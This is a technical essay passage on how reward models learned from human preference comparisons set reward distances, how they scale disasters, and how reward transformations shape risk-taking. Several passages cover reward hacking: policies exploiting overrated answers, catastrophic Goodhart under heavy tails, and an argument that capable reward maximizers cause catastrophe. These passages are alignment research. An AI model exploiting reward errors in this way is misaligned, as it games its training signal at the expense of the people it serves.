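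The risk attitude changes when consistency differs between comparisons. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, so that B is as good as an even gamble between A and C. If the annotators who compare A with B have c = 2 and those who compare B with C have c = 1, the fitted gaps are 2 and 1. The agent would refuse the gamble unless the chance of C was above 67%. If the two groups swapped tasks, it would accept the gamble whenever the chance of C was above 33%.

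Careless labels also distort the reward distances. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, the earlier frequencies of 90% and 99% become 86% and 94.1%, and the logistic link gives B a reward of 1.82 and C a reward of 2.77. B moves from 48% to 66% of the way from A to C, so the agent switches from the gamble to B. Random clicks shrink the reward gap between A and C much more than the gap between A and B, which makes the agent look cautious.

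*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) writes the probability of a choice as a function of the reward gap between two answers divided by the noise in judging them. Standard practice sets this noise to the same value for every answer, even though some topics are harder to judge than others. Sun compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. If annotators' errors are three times as large on legal questions as on recipes, the same true improvement will receive a third as much reward on a legal question. If training has to trade one against the other, it will favour the recipes.

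The noise can also differ between answers to the same prompt. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents the general form of Thurstone's model, in which each answer has its own variance. Suppose C is long and technical, so that errors in comparisons with it have twice the usual standard deviation. For C to beat A 99% of the time, its reward must then be 4.65 above A's instead of 2.33. This moves B from 55% to 28% of the way from A to C, so the agent should take the even gamble, although the frequencies and the normal curve are unchanged. Sun suggests that a reward model could learn the noise as well as the reward. This would be hard with one label per pair, because a small gap and a noisy comparison both lead to mixed labels.

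Finally, datasets usually record only which answer won. If a developer collects several votes on a pair and keeps only the majority's choice, a 60% majority and a 99% majority are recorded the same way. With a single label, the loss is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, and it keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. It falls at a rate of 1 − P, which shrinks from 0.5 at equal rewards to 0.1 at a gap of 2.20 and 0.01 at 4.60, but never reaches zero. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can stop the gap from growing, as can limits on the reward model or the end of training. Zhao notes that DPO, which uses the same logistic loss, can also keep widening the margin when the labels hardly conflict. Some of the distances in a learned reward therefore depend on how long the developer trained it.

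### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate distances, because the best answer stays the best under any strictly increasing function of the true reward. A system that chooses the answer with the highest reward from A, B and C will return C whether their rewards are 0, 2.20 and 4.60 or 0, 1.28 and 2.33. On this view, the Bradley-Terry model is one of several ways to learn the order. Sun and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and found the classifier an effective alternative.

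The argument is correct for the settings they name, which are choosing among sampled answers and contextual bandits, where a system sees a request, takes one action and receives the reward for it. In both, the system can choose the option with the highest reward. The argument fails when the system has to choose between B and an action that leads to A or C by chance, because the order of A, B and C doesn't determine whether that action is better than B. If annotators had ranked the uncertain action against B, the order would again be enough. The argument also fails, as Whitfill and Slocum's theorem implies, when improving the answers to some prompts makes the answers to others worse.

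Reward distances matter in ordinary training even when nothing is uncertain, because training limits how far the policy may move from the starting model. Kallus shows that the best policy under such a limit spreads its probability over many answers, and that the reward gaps determine how much each answer gets. To find this policy, a developer needs to know the rewards up to an additive constant for each prompt and a common positive factor. Distances also affect the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward varies too little across the answers that the starting policy produces. A reward model that orders answers more accurately can therefore be worse for training than a less accurate one.

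Kallus tested what happens when the assumed curve is wrong, using simulated annotators whose true curve was a mixture of two shifted logistic curves. If A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, annotators with the largest simulated shift choose B over A 75% of the time and C over A 94% of the time. From these frequencies, the standard logistic curve places B 40% of the way from A to C instead of 75%. In the simulations, DPO, which assumes the logistic curve, earned less reward as the shift grew, while the best of the methods that learn the curve kept its lead. A small experiment with a Qwen3 language model, 5,000 prompts and four repetitions showed the same pattern. The mixture curve always rises with the reward gap, so more frequent wins still meant higher rewards, and DPO's disadvantage came from misjudging the distances.

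Zhang and Ying ran a similar test on two simulated robots. When the simulated annotators followed a linear link instead of a logistic one, the final return of one method that assumes the logistic link fell from about 1,734 to 1,346 on the first robot and from 3,079 to 2,831 on the second. Their own method, which estimates only which of two policies is better, lost about 50 on each. However, the return of an evolutionary method that uses no link also fell from 1,858 to 1,443 on the second robot, so some of the losses may have come from less informative labels. Zhang and Ying's method also still needs distances, because their theory assumes that annotators compare the average returns of two batches of trajectories. The annotators themselves must therefore weigh good outcomes against bad ones, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may not do this accurately for large batches.

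## Disasters and other extreme outcomes in a learned reward

Annotators should reject a disastrous answer, such as advice that would kill the user, in every comparison with an ordinary reply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite reward gap gives a rejection rate of 100%.

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another in all five of their games. The fit that makes these results most probable gives the winner a 100% chance of winning the next game, which requires an infinite gap in strength. Under a condition Ford published in 1957, the fitted strengths are finite only if, however the players are divided into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. When the "players" are answers being compared, an answer that never wins breaks this condition, because as a group of one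 it has never beaten the rest.

An agent that saw an infinite gap in reward between disasters and other outcomes would refuse every action with any chance of disaster, which would rule out almost everything useful. Real reward models give disasters finite rewards, but when the rankings unanimously place disasters below other outcomes, the training procedure determines the size of the gap.

### What sets the gap

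A common fix for unanimous results is to add a small number k of imaginary wins to each side. After n unanimous comparisons, the gap is then ln((n + k)/k). With k = 0.5, 100 comparisons give a gap of about 5.3 and 10,000 give about 9.9. Each tenfold increase in data adds only about 2.3 to the gap, so a gap of 1,000 would take roughly 10⁴³⁴ comparisons.

The choice of k affects the gap as much as the data does. Glickman suggests choosing k by asking how likely a player is to win again after a single win. An answer of 75% gives k = 0.5, while an answer of 99% gives k = 1/98 and raises the gap after 100 comparisons from 5.3 to 9.2. Another fix is a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared rewards from the quantity being maximized. With a multiple of 1, the gap is about 3.4 after 100 comparisons and about 7.2 after 10,000.

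Statisticians who only want a ranking can largely ignore these differences. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, found in numerical studies that the order of the items is robust to the size of such an adjustment. The distances between the items do depend on its size.

Early stopping also limits the gap. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) note in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that InstructGPT's developers saw their reward model's predictions on new comparisons get worse after one pass through the data. If each training step widens the gap in proportion to the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss, training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to a large gap.

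Mislabelled comparisons limit the gap in learned reward between a disaster and the outcomes it is compared with, and more data can't raise that limit. If annotators click the wrong answer 1% of the time, a disaster loses only 99% of its comparisons, and the gap settles near ln 99, or 4.6.

The number of comparisons can even reverse the order of two bad answers. Suppose annotators reject a gratuitous insult 10,000 times and the lethal advice 100 times, always in favour of the same ordinary reply, and never compare the two directly. With k = 0.5, the insult ends up 9.9 below the ordinary reply and the lethal advice 5.3 below it, so the reward model would rate the lethal advice as better than the insult.

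A single wrong label on a rare outcome can do even more damage. Zhu and colleagues consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, where annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The Bradley-Terry model gives the third option a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, an unregularized fit scores it infinitely far above the first. Their remedy gradually replaces the labels with the model's predictions, so rarely compared pairs have little influence. This protects against a chance win, but it would also weaken the only evidence about a disaster that appears once in the data.

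### From the gap to a choice

The gap in reward between an agent's present answer and a disaster determines how much risk of disaster the agent will accept. Suppose the present answer has a reward of 0, and the agent can attempt an improvement that annotators prefer to it 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives the improvement a reward of ln 1.5, or 0.405. The attempt has a probability p of ending in a disaster, which has a reward of −D. The agent makes the attempt when (1 − p) × 0.405 exceeds p × D, so p must be below 0.405/(0.405 + D).

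| What determines the gap | Gap D | Highest chance of disaster accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited comparisons, 1% label error | 4.6 | 8.1% |
| 100 unanimous comparisons, k = 0.5 | 5.3 | 7.1% |
| 100 unanimous comparisons, k = 1/98 | 9.2 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 unanimous comparisons, k = 0.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| A true loss of 1,000 units | 1,000 | 0.04% |

This calculation illustrates how large the error can be, but it doesn't describe any measured system. If the disaster is really 1,000 units bad, an agent that accepts a 3.9% risk of it loses about 39 units on average for an expected gain of about 0.39.

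Saturation also changes how the agent chooses between harms. With 1% label error, a true loss of 10 and a true loss of 1,000 both appear as a loss of about 4.6. Given a choice between a certain loss of 10 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, the agent values the certain loss at −4.6 and the gamble at −2.3. It therefore takes the gamble, which is a strongly risk-seeking choice relative to the true losses.

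### Small changes near certainty

Even when annotators aren't quite unanimous, a small change in a frequency near 0% or 100% can change the reward a lot. Near 50%, one extra percentage point adds about 0.04 to the reward gap. Going from 98.01% to 99.99%, about two points, raises the gap from 3.9 to 9.2. In the gamble above, that increase would lower the highest acceptable chance of disaster from 9.4% to 4.2%.

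Xu and Kankanhalli studied how this affects comparisons that aren't in the data. In their example, annotators prefer the first option to the second 99% of the time and the second to the third 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the 2% correctly, but one estimates the 99% as 99.99% and the other as 98.01%. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the first option beats the third 99.5% of the time under the first model and 50% under the second. (The paper prints 96% instead of 99.5%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Two models that look almost the same on the training data can therefore make very different predictions about a new pair.

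Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model, with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the examples comparing them, and the researchers varied how often the second was preferred to the third. No example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference between those two swung from near 0% to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the data. Some swings occurred where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli suggest may be due to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in training. The experiment therefore supports the general worry about sensitivity more than the theory's exact formula.

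They conclude that developers must either accept this fragility or weaken the strong preferences. Weakening the preference against a disaster also makes the agent assign it a smaller loss, a drawback that their analysis of robustness doesn't include.

### Rewards beyond the training data

At the upper end of the scale, a reward model can rate answers too highly. It has to extrapolate to answers unlike any that annotators compared, and some of its errors there will be large and positive. Training then raises the probability of these overrated answers because it can't distinguish them from good ones.

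In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in which a starting model almost always gives a good answer, and an automated judge scores that answer correctly but overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose the good answer has a true reward and a score of 0, while bad answers appear once in a thousand and have a true reward of −1 but a score of +1. The judge's mean squared error across the starting model's answers is only 0.004. Yet a policy that fully maximizes the judge's score with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 will give bad answers about 96% of the time.

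Labelling more typical answers is an inefficient way to find this error. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample answers that training is likely to favour and have experts label those. In their simple model, where each label corrects only its own answer, labelling typical answers takes more labels than this method, by a factor proportional to the rarity of the bad answers. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), corrections based on the targeted samples reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, while corrections based on typical samples did not.

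Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that this reduced the gap between measured and true reward, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger grows with the agent's ability. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment is safe because it is too incompetent to do much harm, but a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. A comparison with two possible answers supplies at most one bit of that information.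 The argument depends on the reward staying fixed and the agent optimizing it without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

### Heavy tails and "catastrophic Goodhart"

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail to protect against such errors when extreme rewards are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting model.

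The proof uses policies that make a few extreme answers slightly less rare. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives these answers 1% of the time gains about 10 or more in expected reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that gives one answer in 100,000 a score above a million gains at least as much, at a divergence of only about 0.00015. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

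The second policy behaves like the starting model 99,999 times out of 100,000, and its whole advantage comes from the one remaining answer. An agent that maximizes expected reward will accept such a long shot if it raises the average. If the enormous score for that answer is a mistake, the policy has given up a little ordinary quality for an answer that is no better than usual, or for a disaster that the reward model scored highly.

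Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for unusually high-scoring sequences, but found none that would raise the average reward much without a large KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average by about 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13.4.

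These measurements cover only two small models from the early years of the method, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible answers. The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. Light tails alone don't make a reward safe, however, because the reassuring part of the theory assumes that errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption, and they offer the violation as an explanation for earlier experiments in which stronger optimization of a reward model eventually made answers worse.

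Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later produced heavy tails deliberately in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They raised the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of all answers, but with a power of 8, rewards of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256. They trained a small language model on the altered rewards with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model to evaluate the answers. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the evaluator's score rose at first and then collapsed. A Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, mostly prevented the collapse. They found the same pattern when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses directly. The evaluator was also a learned model, so its scores only approximate quality, but the experiment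 shows that changing the distances between rewards can ruin training even when the ranking stays the same.

### Remedies and the size of disaster each one assumes

Graded labels let annotators mark a disaster as "significantly worse" instead of merely worse, which seems to supply the missing information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to use such labels, most of which rely on numbers that the developer chooses by hand. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, so that a "significantly better" answer had to lead by 3 more than usual. With 1% label error, a margin of 3 raises the disaster gap from 4.6 to about 7.6, but the agent in the earlier gamble would still accept a 5% risk. Lambert reports that Llama 3's developers dropped the margins because they helped less as training grew.

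Another method multiplies the loss on strong preferences by up to 3. This acts like collecting up to three times as many comparisons. It adds at most about 1.1 to the gap after smoothing and does not correct label error.

Soft labels assign a probability to each grade, for example 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". These probabilities fix the reward gaps at 2.94 and 0.62, so an agent would accept a 17% chance of an outcome in the worst grade in exchange for a negligible improvement. Ordinary label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, has a similar effect. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends it for strongly preferred pairs because reward models tend to overfit them. That advice is sensible for predicting choices, but 5% smoothing also caps the reward gap for every disaster at 2.94.

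Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data, which removes the hand-set numbers. Their method predicts the grade of new pairs to within one level about 85% of the time. But the top grade has no upper boundary, so it covers everything from a very poor answer to a lethal one. If annotators always give a disaster the top grade, its gap again grows without limit unless regularization stops it. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that an unregularized fit can be unbounded when it sorts every training example correctly.

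Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a fixed target for the gap instead. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) explains that IPO's designers wanted to stop DPO from overfitting and ignoring the KL penalty when preferences are nearly certain. When the same pair is labeled repeatedly, IPO's formula makes the gap proportional to how far the choice frequency is from 50%. A unanimous rejection therefore produces a gap five times as large as a 60% preference does, however terrible the rejected answer is.

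Developers can also score harm separately from general quality. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate answers from 0 to 1 on safety rules, averaged the five most relevant ratings and labelled the answer with the higher average as better. The resulting reward model topped a safety leaderboard in January 2025. But the range of the ratings limits how much any one failure can lower the average. An answer that scores 0 on one rule and 1 on the other four averages 0.8, and beats an answer that scores 0.75 on all five, even if the single failure would be fatal. The reward model learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry model, so the saturation problem also applies to a disaster that always loses.

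A developer can use a hard constraint instead of assigning the disaster a reward. The constraint forbids any action whose chance of disaster exceeds a limit, and the agent maximizes reward among the remaining actions. A limit of zero treats the disaster as infinitely bad. With a limit of 0.01%, the agent ignores risks below the limit and rejects risks above it, however large the benefit. For the improvement worth 0.405, an agent without the constraint would choose the same cutoff if the disaster were about 4,050 units bad. For an improvement worth ten times as much, the same limit implies a disaster about ten times as bad.

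Limiting the probability of disaster is the most direct remedy when a developer knows what to forbid, because people can discuss such a limit more easily than a reward of −4,050. It still requires an estimate of how likely each action is to cause a disaster. A classifier's training data may include few disasters or none, and if it estimates a 1% risk as 0.001%, the constraint will allow the action.

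## Reshaping the reward and the penalty for leaving the starting model

The examples so far have mostly left out the KL penalty and used the reward model's numbers unchanged. In practice, a developer chooses the weight of the penalty and can also apply a curve to the rewards before training on them. Both choices change what the trained system does, and the curve also changes which gambles it takes, though neither adds information about people's preferences.

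### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

To find the best policy, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

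β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update in which the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) measures the evidence that an answer is good.

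Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and their rewards are 0, 2.20 and 4.60, as in the earlier logistic example. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 9 and 99, and the best policy produces C about 91% of the time, B 8% and A 1%. With β = 2, the percentages become 71%, 22% and 7%.

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Either one moves the policy further from the starting model but doesn't change which of two gambles has the higher expected reward. More consistent annotators produce larger fitted rewards, so the policy moves further from the starting model even if β stays the same.

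Applying an increasing curve, such as the square root, to each reward keeps A, B and C in the same order, and C still gets the largest boost. But with the square root and β = 1, the best policy now gives C only 61% of the time. The agent also now gives up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of C is above 69%, compared with 48% before.

### Rewarding answers for being good enough

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask which increasing curve a developer should choose. They start from the goal that the trained model should produce the answers the starting model would give if one kept only the good ones, a goal that doesn't mention rewards.

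By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given that it is good is proportional to π₀(y) · P(good | y). Wang and colleagues raise the second factor to the power 1/β so that a developer can control how strongly training favours good answers. The best policy for a reward u is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/β). The two expressions match when

u(y) = ln P(good | y).

This still requires a definition of "good". Wang and colleagues call an answer good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward and σ is the logistic curve. The reward for training is therefore

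u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting the reference reward is essential, because a curve applied to the unshifted numbers would give different results depending on each prompt's arbitrary constant.

The transformed reward rises almost in a straight line far below the reference and flattens above it, never exceeding zero. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the starting model is equally likely to give either and β = 1, training on the raw reward makes the better answer about 10 times as likely as the other, because the odds of winning rise from 99 to 999. Training on the transformed reward makes it only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, times as likely.

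They argue that people would see little difference between two answers that both beat a good reference almost every time, and that a reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. The second reason is strong, but the first depends on the topic. On a medical question, for example, the few annotators who still prefer the reference may have noticed a dangerous dose. The curve assumes that improvements beyond the reference matter little, which the comparisons don't test.

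The curve bends downwards everywhere, so it makes the agent averse to risk in raw reward. The strength of this aversion depends on the reference, which the developer chooses. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of the 85th percentile of their rewards.

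In experiments published in 2024, Wang and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, with PaLM-2-XXS as the policy and 220 million parameters in each reward model. They trained on Anthropic's collections of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with several values of β. A larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model evaluated the results. At every distance from the starting model, both rated the policies trained on the transformed reward higher than those trained on the raw reward.

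The transformed reward also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. The policies relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the reward models overvalued. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, as the formula for π* predicts. Applying the curve with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than training on the raw reward.

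### Adding helpfulness and harmlessness

The same derivation gives a way to combine two reward models. Suppose that, for a given answer, the judgement of whether it is helpful is independent of the judgement of whether it is harmless. The probability that it is good in both respects is then the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

u = ln σ(r_help − r_help,ref) + ln σ(r_harm − r_harm,ref).

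Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats each reference 90% of the time with one that beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. The raw rewards sum to about 4.39 for each answer, so training favours neither. The transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

Since neither term can rise above zero, even extreme helpfulness can make up for only a limited amount of harm, whereas with raw rewards there is no such limit. An answer that is exactly as helpful as its reference can gain at most ln 2 by becoming more helpful, which would offset a fall in its harmlessness win rate from 50% to 25%, but no further.

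Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. The transformed sum did substantially better, both in reinforcement learning and when a system sampled up to 191 answers and returned the highest-scoring one. It also did better when the policy had moved only slightly from the starting model. The policy exploits few errors in the reward models at that stage, so the advantage probably came from how the sum treats answers that fail on one count.

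### Bounded rewards after 2024

Later work mostly tried to make training more stable. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its method, Preference As Reward, drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref) instead, averaged over several reference answers. The reward is then the estimated probability of beating the reference model, which always lies between 0 and 1.

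They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. After correction for length, the policy trained on raw reward won only 0.1% of comparisons, because its answers had become much worse while its reward kept rising. The policy trained on the log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues won 47.6%, and the one trained on the sigmoid reward won 70.8%.

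The size of this advantage depends on the training setup. Fu and colleagues found no collapse with raw rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base, and a smaller benefit under GRPO. GRPO has no critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward, and they think large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. They also report that their method mainly kept the policy from getting worse later in training and did little to improve its best version. These are good reasons to limit a reward, but they concern the training algorithm rather than people's attitudes to risk.

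The sigmoid nevertheless gives the agent such an attitude, because its curve bends upwards below the reference and downwards above it. The agent therefore seeks risk among poor outcomes and avoids it among good ones. The table applies each reward to A, B and C from the earlier example, and shows the probability of C above which the agent would choose a gamble between A and C over getting B for certain.

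| Reward used in training | Reference is A | Reference is B | Reference is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, r | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Log-sigmoid, ln σ(r − r_ref) | 86% | 73% | 54% |
| Sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref) | 82% | 49% | 15% |

With the sigmoid, changing the reference from the worst answer to the best turns a cautious agent into one that takes gambles unlikely to succeed, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in every cell.

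In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) take their reward curve from the economics of risk. Above a threshold, the reward follows a standard utility function with adjustable risk aversion. Below the threshold, it falls in a straight line whose slope the developer sets. They tried several settings and kept those with the highest average win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness: a threshold of zero, a logarithm above it and doubled losses below it.

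With these settings, an even chance of a raw reward of 1 or −1 is worth (0.69 − 2)/2, or about −0.65, the same as a certain raw reward of about −0.33. The agent would therefore accept a smaller certain loss to avoid a gamble whose average raw reward is zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the curve to the harmlessness reward of a Gemma 2B model and left the helpfulness reward unchanged. A larger Gemma model judged the resulting answers more harmless than those from an ordinary sum of the rewards in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%.

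The curve comes from a theory of choice under risk, but nobody estimated its shape from people's choices between gambles. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because the same threshold can be strict for one prompt and lenient for another unless the developer first centres the rewards.

### A family of objectives

All of these rewards except the one borrowed from economics belong to a family described by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that people prefer answer y to a comparison answer y′, which comes from a distribution μ. The developer picks a function Ψ that never decreases, and training maximizes

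E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The best policy has the same form as before, with the average of Ψ over the comparison answers in place of the reward. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this average is r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF and DPO. If Ψ is the logarithm and there is only one comparison answer, the result is the log-sigmoid reward. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is IPO, whose reward is an answer's average chance of winning. The sigmoid reward is an estimate of this chance, computed with a reward model.

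The next table shows how much each reward changes when an answer's win rate against a single reference changes. The last column covers the earlier gamble, with the agent's present answer as the reference. The agent can attempt an improvement that would win 60% of comparisons with that answer, but it risks producing a disastrous answer that would win 1%.

| Function Ψ(p) | Win rate rises from 50% to 60% | Win rate rises from 99% to 99.9% | Win rate falls from 50% to 1% | Highest chance of disaster accepted |
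|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +0.405 | +2.31 | −4.60 | 8.1% |
| Logarithm | +0.182 | +0.009 | −3.91 | 4.5% |
| Identity | +0.100 | +0.009 | −0.49 | 16.9% |

Both bounded and half-bounded rewards remove the incentive to chase tiny gains near certainty. But the identity function also limits the loss from a disaster, so the agent would accept an almost 17% chance of disaster even if annotators never preferred it. The logarithm makes the agent more cautious than the log-odds do, but it can't show how bad the disaster would actually be.

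Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who designed IPO, show why the KL penalty fails when annotators are unanimous and the reward gap is set by the log-odds of their preferences. The gap is then infinite, so the best policy never gives the rejected answer, however large the penalty's weight β is. Unanimity is common in small samples. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about half the time.

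Suppose that training uses the identity function, there are only two answers, people always prefer the first, and each comparison answer is equally likely to be either one. The first answer then has an average win rate of 75% and the second 25%, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as even. This gap of 0.5 multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the first answer by exp(0.5/β), which is about 1.65 when β = 1 and 148 when β = 0.1. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) write IPO's loss as the squared difference between 1/(2β) and the logarithm of the factor by which the model being trained has changed these odds. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF often avoids the problem in practice because the reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite reward gap.

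The identity function makes the result depend on which answers people compare, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's formula to separate this effect from that of the starting model. If nearly all comparison answers resemble A, the chance of success the agent requires before gambling on C is close to the 82% in the earlier table, and if nearly all resemble C, it is close to 15%. Calandriello and colleagues study a version of IPO that draws both answers from the current policy. As that policy improves, the comparison answers get stronger, so the chance of success it requires can fall during training even though nobody's preferences have changed.

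Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask whether the comparisons themselves favour one function. They require a measure of a model's quality to rise with the probability that people prefer its answers, and to weight each answer by how often the model gives it. The only measures that meet these requirements are average win rates after some increasing function has transformed the probabilities, and the requirements don't determine which increasing function to use.

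Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model and without a KL penalty, every increasing function has the same best policy. That policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, because that answer beats any comparison answer most often. This result extends the earlier argument that order is enough, and it has the same limits. In their experiments, how well training optimized an objective was a better predictor of performance than the choice of objective. This is a good reason not to expect a cleverer curve to raise win rates much, but win rates don't measure how a system chooses between gambles.

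### When the penalty makes an agent seek risk

The penalty can affect risky choices without changing the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 1 and a risky one has an expected reward of 1.5, but the starting model takes the safe action 90% of the time. The best policy takes the risky action only about 15% of the time with β = 1, but 94% of the time with β = 0.1. The agent is neutral towards risk in reward in both cases. It looks cautious with β = 1 because the penalty keeps it close to the starting model, which usually takes the safe action.

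A real attitude to risk can arise if the developer applies the formula for π* to whole trajectories. In a random environment, a trajectory depends on both the agent's actions and chance. Multiplying its probability by exp(r/β) therefore favours lucky events as well as good actions.

For example, suppose the safe action has a reward of 1 and the risky action is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 2. The starting model takes each action half the time, and β = 1. Both actions have an expected reward of 1, so if the penalty applies only to the action probabilities, the best policy leaves them at 50%. If whole trajectories are weighted instead, the safe action gets a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. The risky action gets the average of exp(0) and exp(2), or 4.19, so its probability rises to 61%.

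The sure reward V that would get the same weight as the risky action satisfies exp(V/β) = E[exp(r/β)], which gives

V = β · ln E[exp(r/β)].

For the risky action, V is ln 4.19, or about 1.43, although the average reward is 1. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, V is never below the average. Changing the sign of the reward inside the exponential and the sign of the result gives the pessimistic mirror of this formula,

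V = −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)],

which values the same action at about 0.57. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this kind of value as the certainty equivalent under an exponential utility curve, with the direction of the bend deciding between risk aversion and risk seeking.

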